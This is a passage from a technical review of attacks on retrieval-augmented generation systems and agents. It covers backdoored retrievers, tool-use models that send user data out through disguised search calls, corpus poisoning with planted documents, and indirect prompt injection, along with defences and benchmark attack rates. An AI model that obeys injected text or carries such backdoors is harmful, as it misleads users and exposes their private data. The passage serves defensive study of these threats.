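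| Retriever | Precision, medical | Precision, general | Planted document ranked first on target queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.82 | Not applicable |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 0.52 | 0.82 | Not applicable |
| Alzheimer's backdoor | 0.51 | 0.82 | 100% medical, 99% general |
| Nutrition backdoor | 0.52 | 0.82 | 97% medical, 98% general |

A developer who checked precision would see that fine-tuning had improved it, or at least not reduced it. Without the backdoor, planted documents reached first place for only 6% to 63% of target queries. The generator still had to follow the instructions. With ten retrieved documents in the context, Llama-3 followed them for 95% of the Alzheimer's queries on the medical collection, and Vicuna for 17%. Clop and Teglia tested only one embedding model. Their generators date from 2023 and 2024, so the retrieval figures are more useful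 today than the generation figures.

In *Your RAG is Unfair*, Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues present BiasRAG, an attack that aims to introduce bias instead of false facts by poisoning the retriever's query encoder. Tran and colleagues explain that the poisoning happens during pretraining and links triggered queries with a demographic group and biased concepts. According to *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2024), a second stage plants biased associations in the knowledge base. The attacker therefore needs influence over both a model that the victim installs and the text in the knowledge base. Accuracy tests are a particularly poor check on this attack, because an answer can be factually correct and still present a group unfairly.

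The consequences depend on what the system is for. In a coding assistant, a backdoored retriever can return vulnerable code for the generator to imitate. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) found that this made the generator more likely to produce insecure code, while the system still performed well on ordinary queries.

The newest of these attacks no longer needs a planted document. In the threat model of Xu, Hua and Xiao, the attacker supplies only the retriever's weights, and the victim uses them to search a knowledge base that the attacker cannot edit. The system is an agent that searches repeatedly, so a bad result can also affect its next query. They tested two retrievers on 1,000 questions from each of two public datasets and planted three kinds of behaviour:

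- Suppressing useful evidence lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points when the trigger was present. Without it, F1 moved by less than two points in either direction.
- Promoting one existing document, an article about Pavia Cathedral, put it first in more than 99.7% of search rounds on triggered questions, whatever the questions were about.
- Prolonging the search, at the strongest setting, raised the number of rounds by 78% to 88% and the time to finish by 80% to 126%, while the answers got worse.

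The triggers included everyday words, so users could activate the backdoor by accident. On 90 unaltered questions that already contained one such word, F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers. A closed, carefully vetted collection may therefore not protect a system from bad retrieval. However, the attacker used knowledge of the documents to train the backdoor. Anyone can get that knowledge for a public collection of scientific papers, but it would be harder to get for a company's private files.

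Rerankers come from the same kinds of supplier and are trained on similar data, so an operator should probably treat them with the same suspicion. Tran and colleagues define training-time backdoors in RAG as backdoors in the retriever or the generator, which leaves out the reranker.

### Tool-use models

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, studied a model that leaks information through its tool calls while its on-screen answers look normal. The attacker fine-tunes an open model for a specialist audience, such as people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, publishes it, and runs a server that poses as a search service. The attack works only if the victim's system lets the model read stored information about the user and send requests to outside addresses. When a question contains a trigger made of ordinary words from the field, the model reads the stored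 information and sends it out in what looks like a search request.

The experiments used three open models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, and invented user data in an isolated environment. The models made the planted sequence of tool calls for 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered questions and for at most 1.2% of general ones. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell by less than 1%. An attack counted as a success if the model issued the calls, even if a system that blocks requests to unknown addresses would have stopped the data from leaving.

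Zhang and Pei also estimated that the attacker could collect about 7.8 of ten items of personal information over five turns of conversation. They calculated this upper bound from the rates for single turns, assuming that the user keeps answering follow-up questions. If there is only a 50% chance at each turn that the user stays engaged and the trigger persists, the estimate falls to 2.6 items.

Two popular filters did little to stop the attack. Both inspect the text that retrieval returns, but the stolen data leaves in the outgoing request.

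### Model files and software dependencies

An attacker may be able to take over a server through a model file, without a backdoor in the weights. Many older models use Python's pickle format, which can contain commands that run as soon as software opens the file. The safetensors format removes this danger by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout. But some models also need custom code from the same repository, and running that code brings the danger back.

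A download usually also includes a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes TFLexAttack, which creates a backdoor without training by altering the tokenizer and the model's embedding dictionary. A company that checks only the main weights file could miss the backdoor.

The rest of the system runs on ordinary software packages, which depend on many others. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to the public Python index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. For five days, people who installed the preview version of PyTorch on Linux could receive the attacker's package, which copied private files from their machines. A similar compromise in a RAG system's ingestion software could expose every document it handles and the passwords it uses to fetch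 them, and testing the models would not reveal it.

### What the defences leave open

A provenance record lists where each model and dataset came from, who changed it and which version is in use. It is most useful after someone discovers a problem, because the operator can quickly find every system that uses the affected model. It can't show that the listed sources were clean. If an attacker has planted 250 documents on the open web, an accurate record will list the open web as the source of the training text. Filtering the text before training can catch some poison, but Souly and colleagues point to work in which the planted response never appeared in the training data, so a filter looking for that response would find nothing.

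A digital signature lets the operator check that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. This defends well against someone who swaps the file on a download site, but not when the publisher is the attacker, as in *RAGLeak*, *Backdoor in the Loop* and the tool-call study, because the malicious file would have a valid signature. The operator also can't tell from a signature whether an honest publisher trained on poisoned data.

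Trigger detection looks for the backdoor itself, usually by checking for unusual patterns in the model's internal representations or by searching for inputs that sharply change its behaviour. Xu, Hua and Xiao tried seven detectors on their retrievers. Two performed close to chance from the start, and the other five became less effective after the attacker processed the model further. The strongest detector's score for separating clean from triggered queries fell from 46.5 to 29.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 50 is perfect. That is still a useful signal, but a clean scan can't rule out a backdoor. A detector that compares queries also can't find the backdoor unless some of them contain the trigger. For tool-use models, Zhang and Pei recommend scanning the tool calls, because the visible answers show almost no sign of the attack.

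Cheng and colleagues suggest looking for unusual clusters among the embeddings in a knowledge base before connecting it to a generator. This might expose a package full of planted texts, though they report no test results. It would not help if the retriever were compromised but the texts were clean.

Retraining on clean data has had mixed results against backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. Chen and colleagues report that their leaking generators remained effective after clean fine-tuning. Xu, Hua and Xiao fine-tuned a backdoored retriever for between 5 and 30 passes over clean data, in some runs after removing 30% of its weights. Triggered questions still scored 23 to 30 points lower than clean ones. They also adapted a method that plants a known backdoor and then removes it, hoping to remove the unknown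 one too. This removed only the known backdoor, so removing one backdoor is little evidence that any other is gone.

Once the operator has identified the faulty model, replacing it with one from an independent supplier is a more dependable repair. If it is an embedding model, the company usually has to embed its whole knowledge base again, because embeddings from different models are not comparable.

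Logs can help identify the faulty part. Xu, Hua and Xiao argue for judging a retriever by the full course of its searches and the resources they use, instead of by isolated results. An operator who kept such records could notice the same cathedral article at the top of unrelated searches, or a group of queries that take twice as long as the rest. The records would not reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

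## How can a planted document change an answer?

Corpus poisoning relies on every model working normally. The retriever returns a planted passage that looks relevant, and the generator treats it as true.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions that a planted text must meet. Under the retrieval condition, it must rank among the k passages that the retriever returns. Under the generation condition, the generator must give the attacker's answer when the text is in its context. For a single planted text, this means that

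P(attacker's answer) = P(text retrieved) × P(generator relies on it, once retrieved)

The page that lists 12 days of leave, ranked just below the correct one, meets the retrieval condition but may fail the generation condition.

Zou and colleagues also tested texts that met only one of the conditions. On Natural Questions, texts that the retriever always returned but that contained no false answer worked for 3% of questions. Texts aimed only at the generator, which the retriever never returned, worked for 2%. Plain false statements, with nothing added to help their ranking, worked for 69%, even though the retriever returned only about half of them. On HotpotQA, it returned nearly all of them, and every attack succeeded. An honest mistake on a wiki page could therefore do the same damage as an attack.

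### The PoisonedRAG experiment

Zou and colleagues first posted their study in 2024. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public datasets, which had separate knowledge bases. For each question, GPT-4 generated a wrong answer, and the team planted five texts supporting it. The retriever returned five passages per question, and the generator was PaLM 2, a Google model that is no longer available.

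| Dataset | Texts in the knowledge base | Correct answers before the attack | Attacker's answer after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS MARCO (Bing searches) | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

The attacker in these tests knows the question and can add five texts, but can't read the knowledge base or query the generator. The results in the table are for the black-box setting, in which the attacker doesn't know the retriever either. Giving the attacker the retriever's parameters made little difference (97%, 94% and 90%), so keeping the choice of embedding model secret is a weak defence. Seven other generators, including GPT-4, gave the attacker's answer to between 88% and 98% of questions in the black-box setting.

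The scoring slightly overstated the attack's success because it counted any response that contained the wrong answer, including one that described the answer as true only in an alternate universe. When the researchers read the responses themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

The planted texts had almost no effect on other questions. The team asked 1,000 of them, and in the black-box setting the retriever returned a planted text for 0.3%. None of the answers changed. An ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the attack, as with a backdoored model.

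### A tiny share of the corpus can fill the context

Five texts are a negligible part of the Natural Questions knowledge base, but they can take up all the space that the generator sees:

share of the corpus = 5 / 2,681,473 ≈ 0.00019%
share of the context = 5 / 5 = 100%

Planted texts made up an average of 96% of the context, rather than all of it, because the retriever occasionally ranked a clean text higher. Enlarging the knowledge base reduces the planted texts' share of it without necessarily changing their share of the context. Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a copy of Wikipedia split into about 21 million passages, and it still succeeded for 95% of the Natural Questions targets. The number of good passages on the same subject matters far more than the size of the knowledge base.

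In the longer version of the study, Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted. These are the black-box success rates:

| Planted passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When one planted passage appeared alongside four clean ones, the model gave the planted answer about half the time. Many of the clean passages were probably on topic but didn't contain the correct answer, so they did little to contradict the planted one.

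Attacks can still succeed when the system retrieves more passages to reduce the planted texts' share of the context. With 50 passages and five planted texts, about 10% of the context was false, and the black-box attack on HotpotQA still succeeded 41% of the time. The longer context also takes more compute to process, and the attacker can respond by planting more texts.

A single planted text can change an answer, so limiting how many pages each contributor may add is not enough either. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents a single-text attack on questions that require several linked facts and tests it on six models. Each attack outperformed earlier ones in its own paper's experiments.

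### Known questions, whole topics and refusals

An attacker who knows the question needs to know very little about the system, and doesn't need the question's exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions from Natural Questions, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87%. Many valuable questions are also easy to guess, such as new employees asking how much leave they get.

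Affecting a whole topic is harder, because the attacker can't prepare for every question. Tran and colleagues describe UniC-RAG, which uses a small shared set of planted texts to influence the answers to many questions. The attacker must know the retriever's parameters, and the attack works well only if the attacker's sample of questions resembles what users ask.

Other attacks on a topic depend on a trigger, such as a company's name. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested three of these, all of which try to make the system refuse any question that contains the trigger. All three assume that the attacker knows the retriever's parameters. The results on Natural Questions varied enormously:

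- AgentPoison succeeded 99% of the time, but its trigger is a string that the attack itself generates, and the user's question has to contain it. An ordinary user would be unlikely to type one.
- BadRAG, which uses a trigger fixed in advance, succeeded 35% of the time when the retriever compared embeddings by cosine similarity and 81% when it used the dot product.
- Phantom, which also uses a fixed trigger, went from 0% to 97% with the same change.

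The dot product gives higher scores to longer vectors as well as to vectors that point in the right direction, so an attacker can exploit both. A developer might not think of the choice between the two measures as a security decision.

An attacker can also try to make the system refuse to answer one known question. Zhang and colleagues tested three such attacks, which succeeded in 59% to 87% of attempts on Natural Questions. One gives the generator an explicit order, so it is also a prompt injection.

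A false answer is usually more dangerous than a refusal. An employee who reads "12 days" has no reason to check with the HR department, as they might if the assistant said it didn't know. Refusals are also easier to prevent in tests. A defence called InstructRAG prompts the generator to explain how the passages support its answer, and to use its own knowledge if they don't help. It cut the success rate of the strongest refusal attack from 87% to 0%, but that of PoisonedRAG, a false-answer attack, only from 62% to 57%. The drop to 0% may not carry over to a company's private files, because Natural Questions covers public facts that a model may have learned in training. The model would not have learned this company's leave rules.

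### Other ways in

Planting a complete false page is the most studied method, but an attacker can interfere at several other points.

A document parser, which extracts text from files, may pick up comments, hidden layers or metadata that a reviewer doesn't see on the page. People who approve documents should check the extracted text as well as the original. A parser can also introduce errors into an accurate document, for example by separating a table's figures from their headings.

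Some systems use graph stores, where software extracts facts from documents and saves them as links between people, products or rules. One false link can affect every question whose answer depends on it. Tran and colleagues say it is still an open question whether these designs reduce the attack surface or only shift it.

Zhang and colleagues found that systems that retrieve images with accompanying text are also vulnerable. The systems matched images to text so loosely that an attacker could attack them by changing only the text.

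Some attacks alter the query by placing a trigger phrase in the standard instructions that accompany a user's question, and plant documents that match that phrase. The attacker must control both the instructions and some of the corpus, which is a demanding requirement.

On the open web, an attacker can use search engine optimisation to push a page into the top results. Tran and colleagues also cite work in which typing errors alone disrupted retrieval. Altering the retriever's weights can distort the ranking without any change to the documents.

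### How far do the results carry over?

In the original datasets, few correct passages were retrieved alongside PoisonedRAG's planted texts. Zhang and colleagues checked the five passages that a system with no planted texts retrieved for each target question in Natural Questions, and usually only one supported the correct answer. They then expanded five datasets by adding 5 or 30 correct texts for each target question. The table shows the attack's success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini as the generator.

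| Attack | Original | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, stronger variant | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Strongest refusal attack | 87% | 5% | 4% |

This is good evidence that an attack is much weaker when the correct answer appears in many places, but the test was close to a best case for the defender. The team knew which questions the attacker had chosen and wrote the extra texts to match them, even including the question itself. An operator can do something similar for common questions by publishing an official list of answers, but not for every question an employee might ask. The extra copies also need updating whenever the policy changes, or they will support the old answer.

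The 62% in the first row is well below the original 97%, mainly because a weaker model wrote the planted texts. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, success rose to 84% with the same generator. Zhang and colleagues used the weaker model to reduce the cost of a very large set of tests. An attacker interested in one question could afford the stronger model, so the benchmark probably understates what a capable attacker could do on the original datasets.

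More complicated RAG designs gave limited protection. Zou and colleagues tested Self-RAG, in which the model judges when to use what it retrieves, and CRAG, which grades the retrieved passages first. The attacks still succeeded 70% to 87% of the time. Black-box attacks on an agent that could search repeatedly succeeded less often, 52% to 72% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried six designs, including ones that search along several paths or in a loop, and texts written for a simple system worked on many of them. FLARE was an exception because it skips retrieval when the model seems able to answer without it. That helps with well-known facts, but an assistant for private files nearly always has to retrieve. Attacks also worked less well in longer conversations, where the system rewrites each question before it searches.

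Two tests from 2026 suggest that the search software makes more difference. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran PoisonedRAG through a pipeline that splits documents into passages and reranks them. With GPT-4o as the generator, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 88% to 13%. Splitting can break up a planted text, and a reranker may demote pieces that don't answer the question by themselves. The experiment added both steps together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

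The protection failed when Nie and colleagues adapted the attack to the pipeline. The adapted attack succeeded 89% to 96% of the time across three datasets and six generators, although the attacker didn't know the exact passage length and had only public models similar to the victim's. The exact percentages need some caution. For PoisonedRAG without reranking, Nie and colleagues report 88% success and 33% accuracy. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the answers must have counted as both right and wrong. Even so, the gap between 13% and 92% on Natural Questions is too large for scoring to explain, so a low success rate for an old attack is weak evidence that a new pipeline is safe.

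Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, found a similar pattern for hybrid search, which combines embeddings with a traditional keyword score:

score = α × v + (1 − α) × b

Here v is the similarity of the embeddings, b is the keyword score, and α sets the balance between them. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose α is 0.5, and a planted passage has an embedding score of 1 but a keyword score of 0.2 because it shares few words with the question. Its total is 0.6. A legitimate passage with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 gets 0.75 and ranks higher.

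Thornton planted pairs of documents in a collection of 67,941 computer security posts and counted how often both documents reached the top five results. Embedding search alone returned 19 of 50 pairs, and hybrid search returned none, though zero of 50 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. When the attack targeted both of the scores that hybrid search combines, 20% to 44% of pairs reached the top five, depending on α, but this test used a smaller sample of 2,000 documents.

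Hybrid search also failed completely on a different collection, a sample of Wikipedia articles, where it returned all 25 planted pairs at every setting. The study did not count these as successful attacks because the pairs also appeared in response to harmless questions, which made them easy to notice. But an attacker who didn't mind being noticed would still have gotten the pairs into the context. Hybrid search is worth having, since many companies use it for better results anyway, but its effect on security depends on the documents.

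Newer generators are still vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on ten models from 2024 and 2025, and it succeeded 54% to 76% of the time. Thornton tested five models, some from early 2026, by placing a planted pair in the context beside five harmless documents. The attack succeeded if the model repeated harmful advice, such as how to get around a login system. Success ranged from 7 of 15 scenarios for GPT-5.3 to 14 of 15 for Llama 4. The rates for false facts could well be higher, because safety training discourages harmful advice but not plausible errors, such as a wrong number of days of leave.

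### Keeping false documents out

All of these experiments start with the planted text already in the knowledge base or the context, so they do not measure how often an attacker would get past an admission check, such as a rule that a manager must approve new pages.

Admission checks should work best where a few people are responsible for each subject. An HR officer would notice a page that says 12 days, but a general administrator who approves hundreds of uploads might not. The checks are much less useful for content from the open web. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

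Provenance records let the system treat documents differently by source after they are added. The assistant could use only HR documents to answer questions about leave, and show the source with each answer. If someone steals a supplier's password, an administrator can remove everything uploaded from that account. But the rule about leave would not stop someone who had stolen an HR account.

Anomaly filters look for planted texts by their statistical properties. One common filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. This filter did little against PoisonedRAG because GPT-4 had written the false statements in fluent prose. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a perplexity filter reduced the attack's success rate from 62% to 60%, and a filter for unusually long embeddings reduced it to 61%. Removing exact duplicates had no effect in the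 original PoisonedRAG study because all the planted texts were worded differently.

TrustRAG did much better. It searches the embeddings for suspicious clusters, then resolves conflicts between the passages that remain. In the benchmark it cut PoisonedRAG's success to 5%, with 68% of answers correct. But in tests by Nie and colleagues on Natural Questions with GPT-4o, the adapted attack still succeeded 69% of the time against TrustRAG, down from 92% without the defense. That attack was designed to get through splitting and reranking rather than TrustRAG, so an attacker who studied TrustRAG might succeed more often.

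Another approach is to examine when documents are retrieved instead of how they look. Thornton recommends comparing how often each document appears for sensitive and for harmless questions, since a planted one may appear only for the questions it targets. But many legitimate documents are just as specialised. A page about resetting passwords should appear only when someone asks about passwords, so a large difference is a reason to inspect a document, not to delete it. *ProGRank* (2026) instead reorders the candidates using signals from the retriever, without a separate model.

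### A vote over isolated passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defense designed to limit the effect of each planted passage on the assumption that some will get through. The generator answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, or from small groups of passages, and the system then combines the answers. A false passage can corrupt the answer from its own passage or group but can't influence how the generator reads the rest.

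Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case because the system can take a majority vote. Suppose the leave assistant retrieves ten passages, including one planted by an attacker that has displaced the lowest-ranked genuine passage. Of the nine genuine passages that remain, six support 22 days, and three old handbook pages support 20.

The answer is safe if the winner's lead among the honest votes is larger than the number of corrupted passages:

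6 − 3 = 3 > 1

At worst, the attacker can add a vote for 20, which makes the result 6 to 4. If the honest votes had split 5 to 4, the lead would not be larger than 1. The attacker could then force a tie, so the method would give no guarantee.

This reasoning doesn't depend on what the planted passage contains. It holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the models, the documents and the question. Xiang and colleagues call the share of questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly its certified accuracy. For short written answers, where simple voting doesn't work, they count keywords across the separate answers or combine the generator's word probabilities. They tested 100 questions per dataset with two small models from 2023:

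| Task | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy, one of ten passages corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA (recent news), multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 53–62% | 26–36% |

A certified accuracy of 38% doesn't mean an attacker can change the other 62% of answers. Some were wrong to begin with, and the method couldn't prove others safe. In tests with actual attacks, at most 15% succeeded.

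The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker plants more passages, because each one adds a false vote and takes the place of a clean passage. With five of ten passages corrupted, certified accuracy is zero. PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question by default, which could be enough to reach that point. When Zhang and colleagues tested RobustRAG against it with only five retrieved passages, the attack succeeded 31% of the time and 43% of answers were correct.

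The vote also counts passages rather than authors, so a supplier who uploads five pages gets five votes. An operator who kept a record of each passage's source through to this step could limit each source to one vote, which would force an attacker to obtain several accounts.

RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long to answer as an ordinary system. It is also poorly suited to questions that need facts from several passages, because no single passage contains the answer. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting these into simpler questions but did not test this.

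### Tracing a bad answer

When a user reports a wrong answer, an operator who has logged the context can check the passages behind it. Zou and colleagues consider manual checking impractical because RAG systems make mistakes for many reasons, most of them unrelated to an attack. In their tests, the system got 17% to 30% of the questions wrong even without an attack. Automated tracing is meant to reduce this work, and *ProGRank* cites methods that trace an attack back to the planted texts so that the operator can remove them.

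A simple test would remove one passage at a time and ask the question again. This could identify a single planted page, but it may fail against several that support each other. With four planted passages out of five, PoisonedRAG still succeeded 88% to 93% of the time, so removing one of five would rarely change the answer. The operator would need to remove passages in groups, such as all those from one author or one day's uploads. Provenance records could also be used to identify these groups.

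Tracing can't begin until someone notices the error, and an employee who had to ask about leave may not know that 12 days is wrong. To catch such errors, operators can regularly ask the system questions they already know the answers to. Because the planted texts in PoisonedRAG had almost no effect on other questions, these tests need to cover the specific facts that an attacker would most want to change.

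## How can retrieved text act as an instruction?

If a supplier's page falsely lists 12 days of leave, the false figure causes the harm. If the page also contains a hidden instruction for the model to refuse questions about sick pay, that instruction is an indirect prompt injection.

For retrieved text to act as an instruction, an attacker has to put it somewhere the system reads from, a query or task has to bring it into the context, and the model has to follow it. The first step is easy on the open web. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that site owners, contributors and outside adversaries can all embed instructions in a page. The attacker doesn't need to know who the victim is. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic notes that if the attack works, one email sent to a thousand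 inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it.

### One stream of text

A generator receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as a single series of tokens, and predicts what comes next. Chat software inserts markers where each party's text begins, so *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) slightly overstates the case when it describes this input as an undifferentiated sequence in which nothing marks out the developer's instructions. But the model learns from examples how to respond to those markers, and no separate mechanism stops a sentence in a retrieved passage from steering the output.

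Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, a program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, and the database runs any SQL the visitor included. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before it processes the text, so the text can't change what the command does.

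A database query can reserve a blank for data, so the database can store a name without interpreting it. Language models have no equivalent. A generator has to interpret a passage to use it, and the same processing lets the wording affect what the generator does next. English also has no formal grammar that separates commands from data. If a handbook says staff must submit a form by Friday, the assistant should report that instruction without acting on it. But if an employee asks the assistant to follow the steps in a setup guide, it should act on them. The right treatment depends on who wrote the text and what the user asked for, and the wording alone may not be enough to determine either.

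Prompt injection is also less reliable than SQL injection, which normally works every time on the same program. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated successful attacks on the models those attacks had originally fooled, and many of the attacks failed. A model that resists an injected text once may therefore not resist it again, so a single test is weak evidence of safety against that text.

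### Misinforming and commanding

A fact-checking filter compares the statements in a passage with trusted sources or other passages. It could catch the page that lists 12 days, because the HR document lists 22. If the page instead gave the correct figure and added the instruction about sick pay, all its statements would be true, and the filter couldn't fact-check the instruction because an instruction is neither true nor false.

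A filter for harmful language may not help either. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, the injected text gets an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking a message as read is a routine action. It is harmful here only because the user needed to see the message, and a filter that inspects only the text can't detect that. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, found that safety classifiers built for conversations transferred poorly to instructions hidden in an agent's environment.

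Some retrieved passages make a false claim that also acts as an instruction. For example, a page might falsely state that staff must copy every leave request to an outside address. The page contains no command to the assistant, but an assistant that submits leave requests might act on it. A detector that looks for commands could miss this page, while a fact-checker might catch it, so an operator has reason to use both.

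### From the first demonstrations to current rates

Greshake and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in 2023, soon after companies began connecting chatbots to the web, and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. Later that year a second team released BIPIA, the first benchmark for the attack, and found that every model they tested was vulnerable to some degree. The team blamed two failings: models did not reliably distinguish information from instructions, and they were not aware that they should ignore instructions in outside content. Those models are long out of date, but most of today's model-level defences still address one of these failings.

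Dziemian and colleagues ran the largest recent public test with detailed results, a competition organized with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, most of them from late 2025. Each of the 41 scenarios specified the user's task, where the attacker could write, and the harmful action the attack had to cause. In almost all of them, the attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply.

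Attacks succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the final results, Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and Gemini failed at least once in all 37. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

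These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, read the reply, and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed promising. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all tries, but dividing by the 67,634 submissions gives 12.8% overall, four times the rate per try. The participants also knew more than most real attackers would, since they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause.

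Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition, has since turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. The table shows the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
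| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. The gap is probably real, because Gray Swan ran the tests and the Claude models went without their injection-specific safeguards. But the tests reused attacks from the contests, and Anthropic left out the models that participants had tailored those attacks to, so none of the attacks were tailored to the models that remain.

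Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after a benchmark update that added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changed how the test handled blocked requests.

Anthropic has since released two more models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. The model also refused malicious user requests least often of those evaluated, so a model can resist instructions injected by third parties without being cautious about its user's requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

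### What happens when the attacker gets better

A second set of tests used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Gray Swan later built a stronger version by training it longer on more varied attacks. The last column shows results with Anthropic's probes added, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. All the models used extended thinking.

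| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

A stronger attacker raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 2.7% to 90.9%, with the same model and scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker highly permissive, because it trained on the scenarios it was tested on and real attackers seldom get 200 tries unnoticed. Those are fair reasons not to treat 90.9% as a forecast, but they don't make 2.7% a better estimate, because that figure reflected the first attacker's limits as much as the model's strength.

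The row for Fable 5.1 includes responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's software passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a classifier flags it as possible hacking. With the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but Fable 5.1 may have faced milder requests because the classifier had already diverted the ones that looked most suspicious.

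Results were much better for agents that operate a web browser. In 110 test environments with ten attempts each, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.6% of the time without safeguards and never with all safeguards on. Anthropic developed these attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them, so the zero success rate doesn't apply to attackers who have studied the newer model or its safeguards.

### Comparing companies

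Companies measure different things. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, the tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. The card also gave a robustness score, where higher is better, instead of an attack rate.

Testing models against the same attacker may still not give a fair comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions, with injected text written by an attacker called Shade. The report warns that Shade had trained against Claude models, and that replaying one model's session on another can produce unexpected behaviour. An attacker that specialises in Claude may make other models look safer than they are. One remedy is to change a single element at a time, as Salbego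 (2026) does in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, which describes a method drawn from a study of 14 models.

*INFUSE*, a test from outside the large companies, combined 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models. A substantial fraction succeeded, and models rarely refused openly, so a user would often have had no warning. More capable models were not necessarily more robust, so buying the most capable one is not a dependable defence. Dziemian and colleagues had similarly found only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship between scores on a hard science exam and attack rates (r = −0.31).

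None of these rates measures whether a RAG system would retrieve the injected text, because the testers gave it directly to the model. A page with hidden instructions, like a page with false information, works only if the retriever returns it.

### From a success rate to a risk

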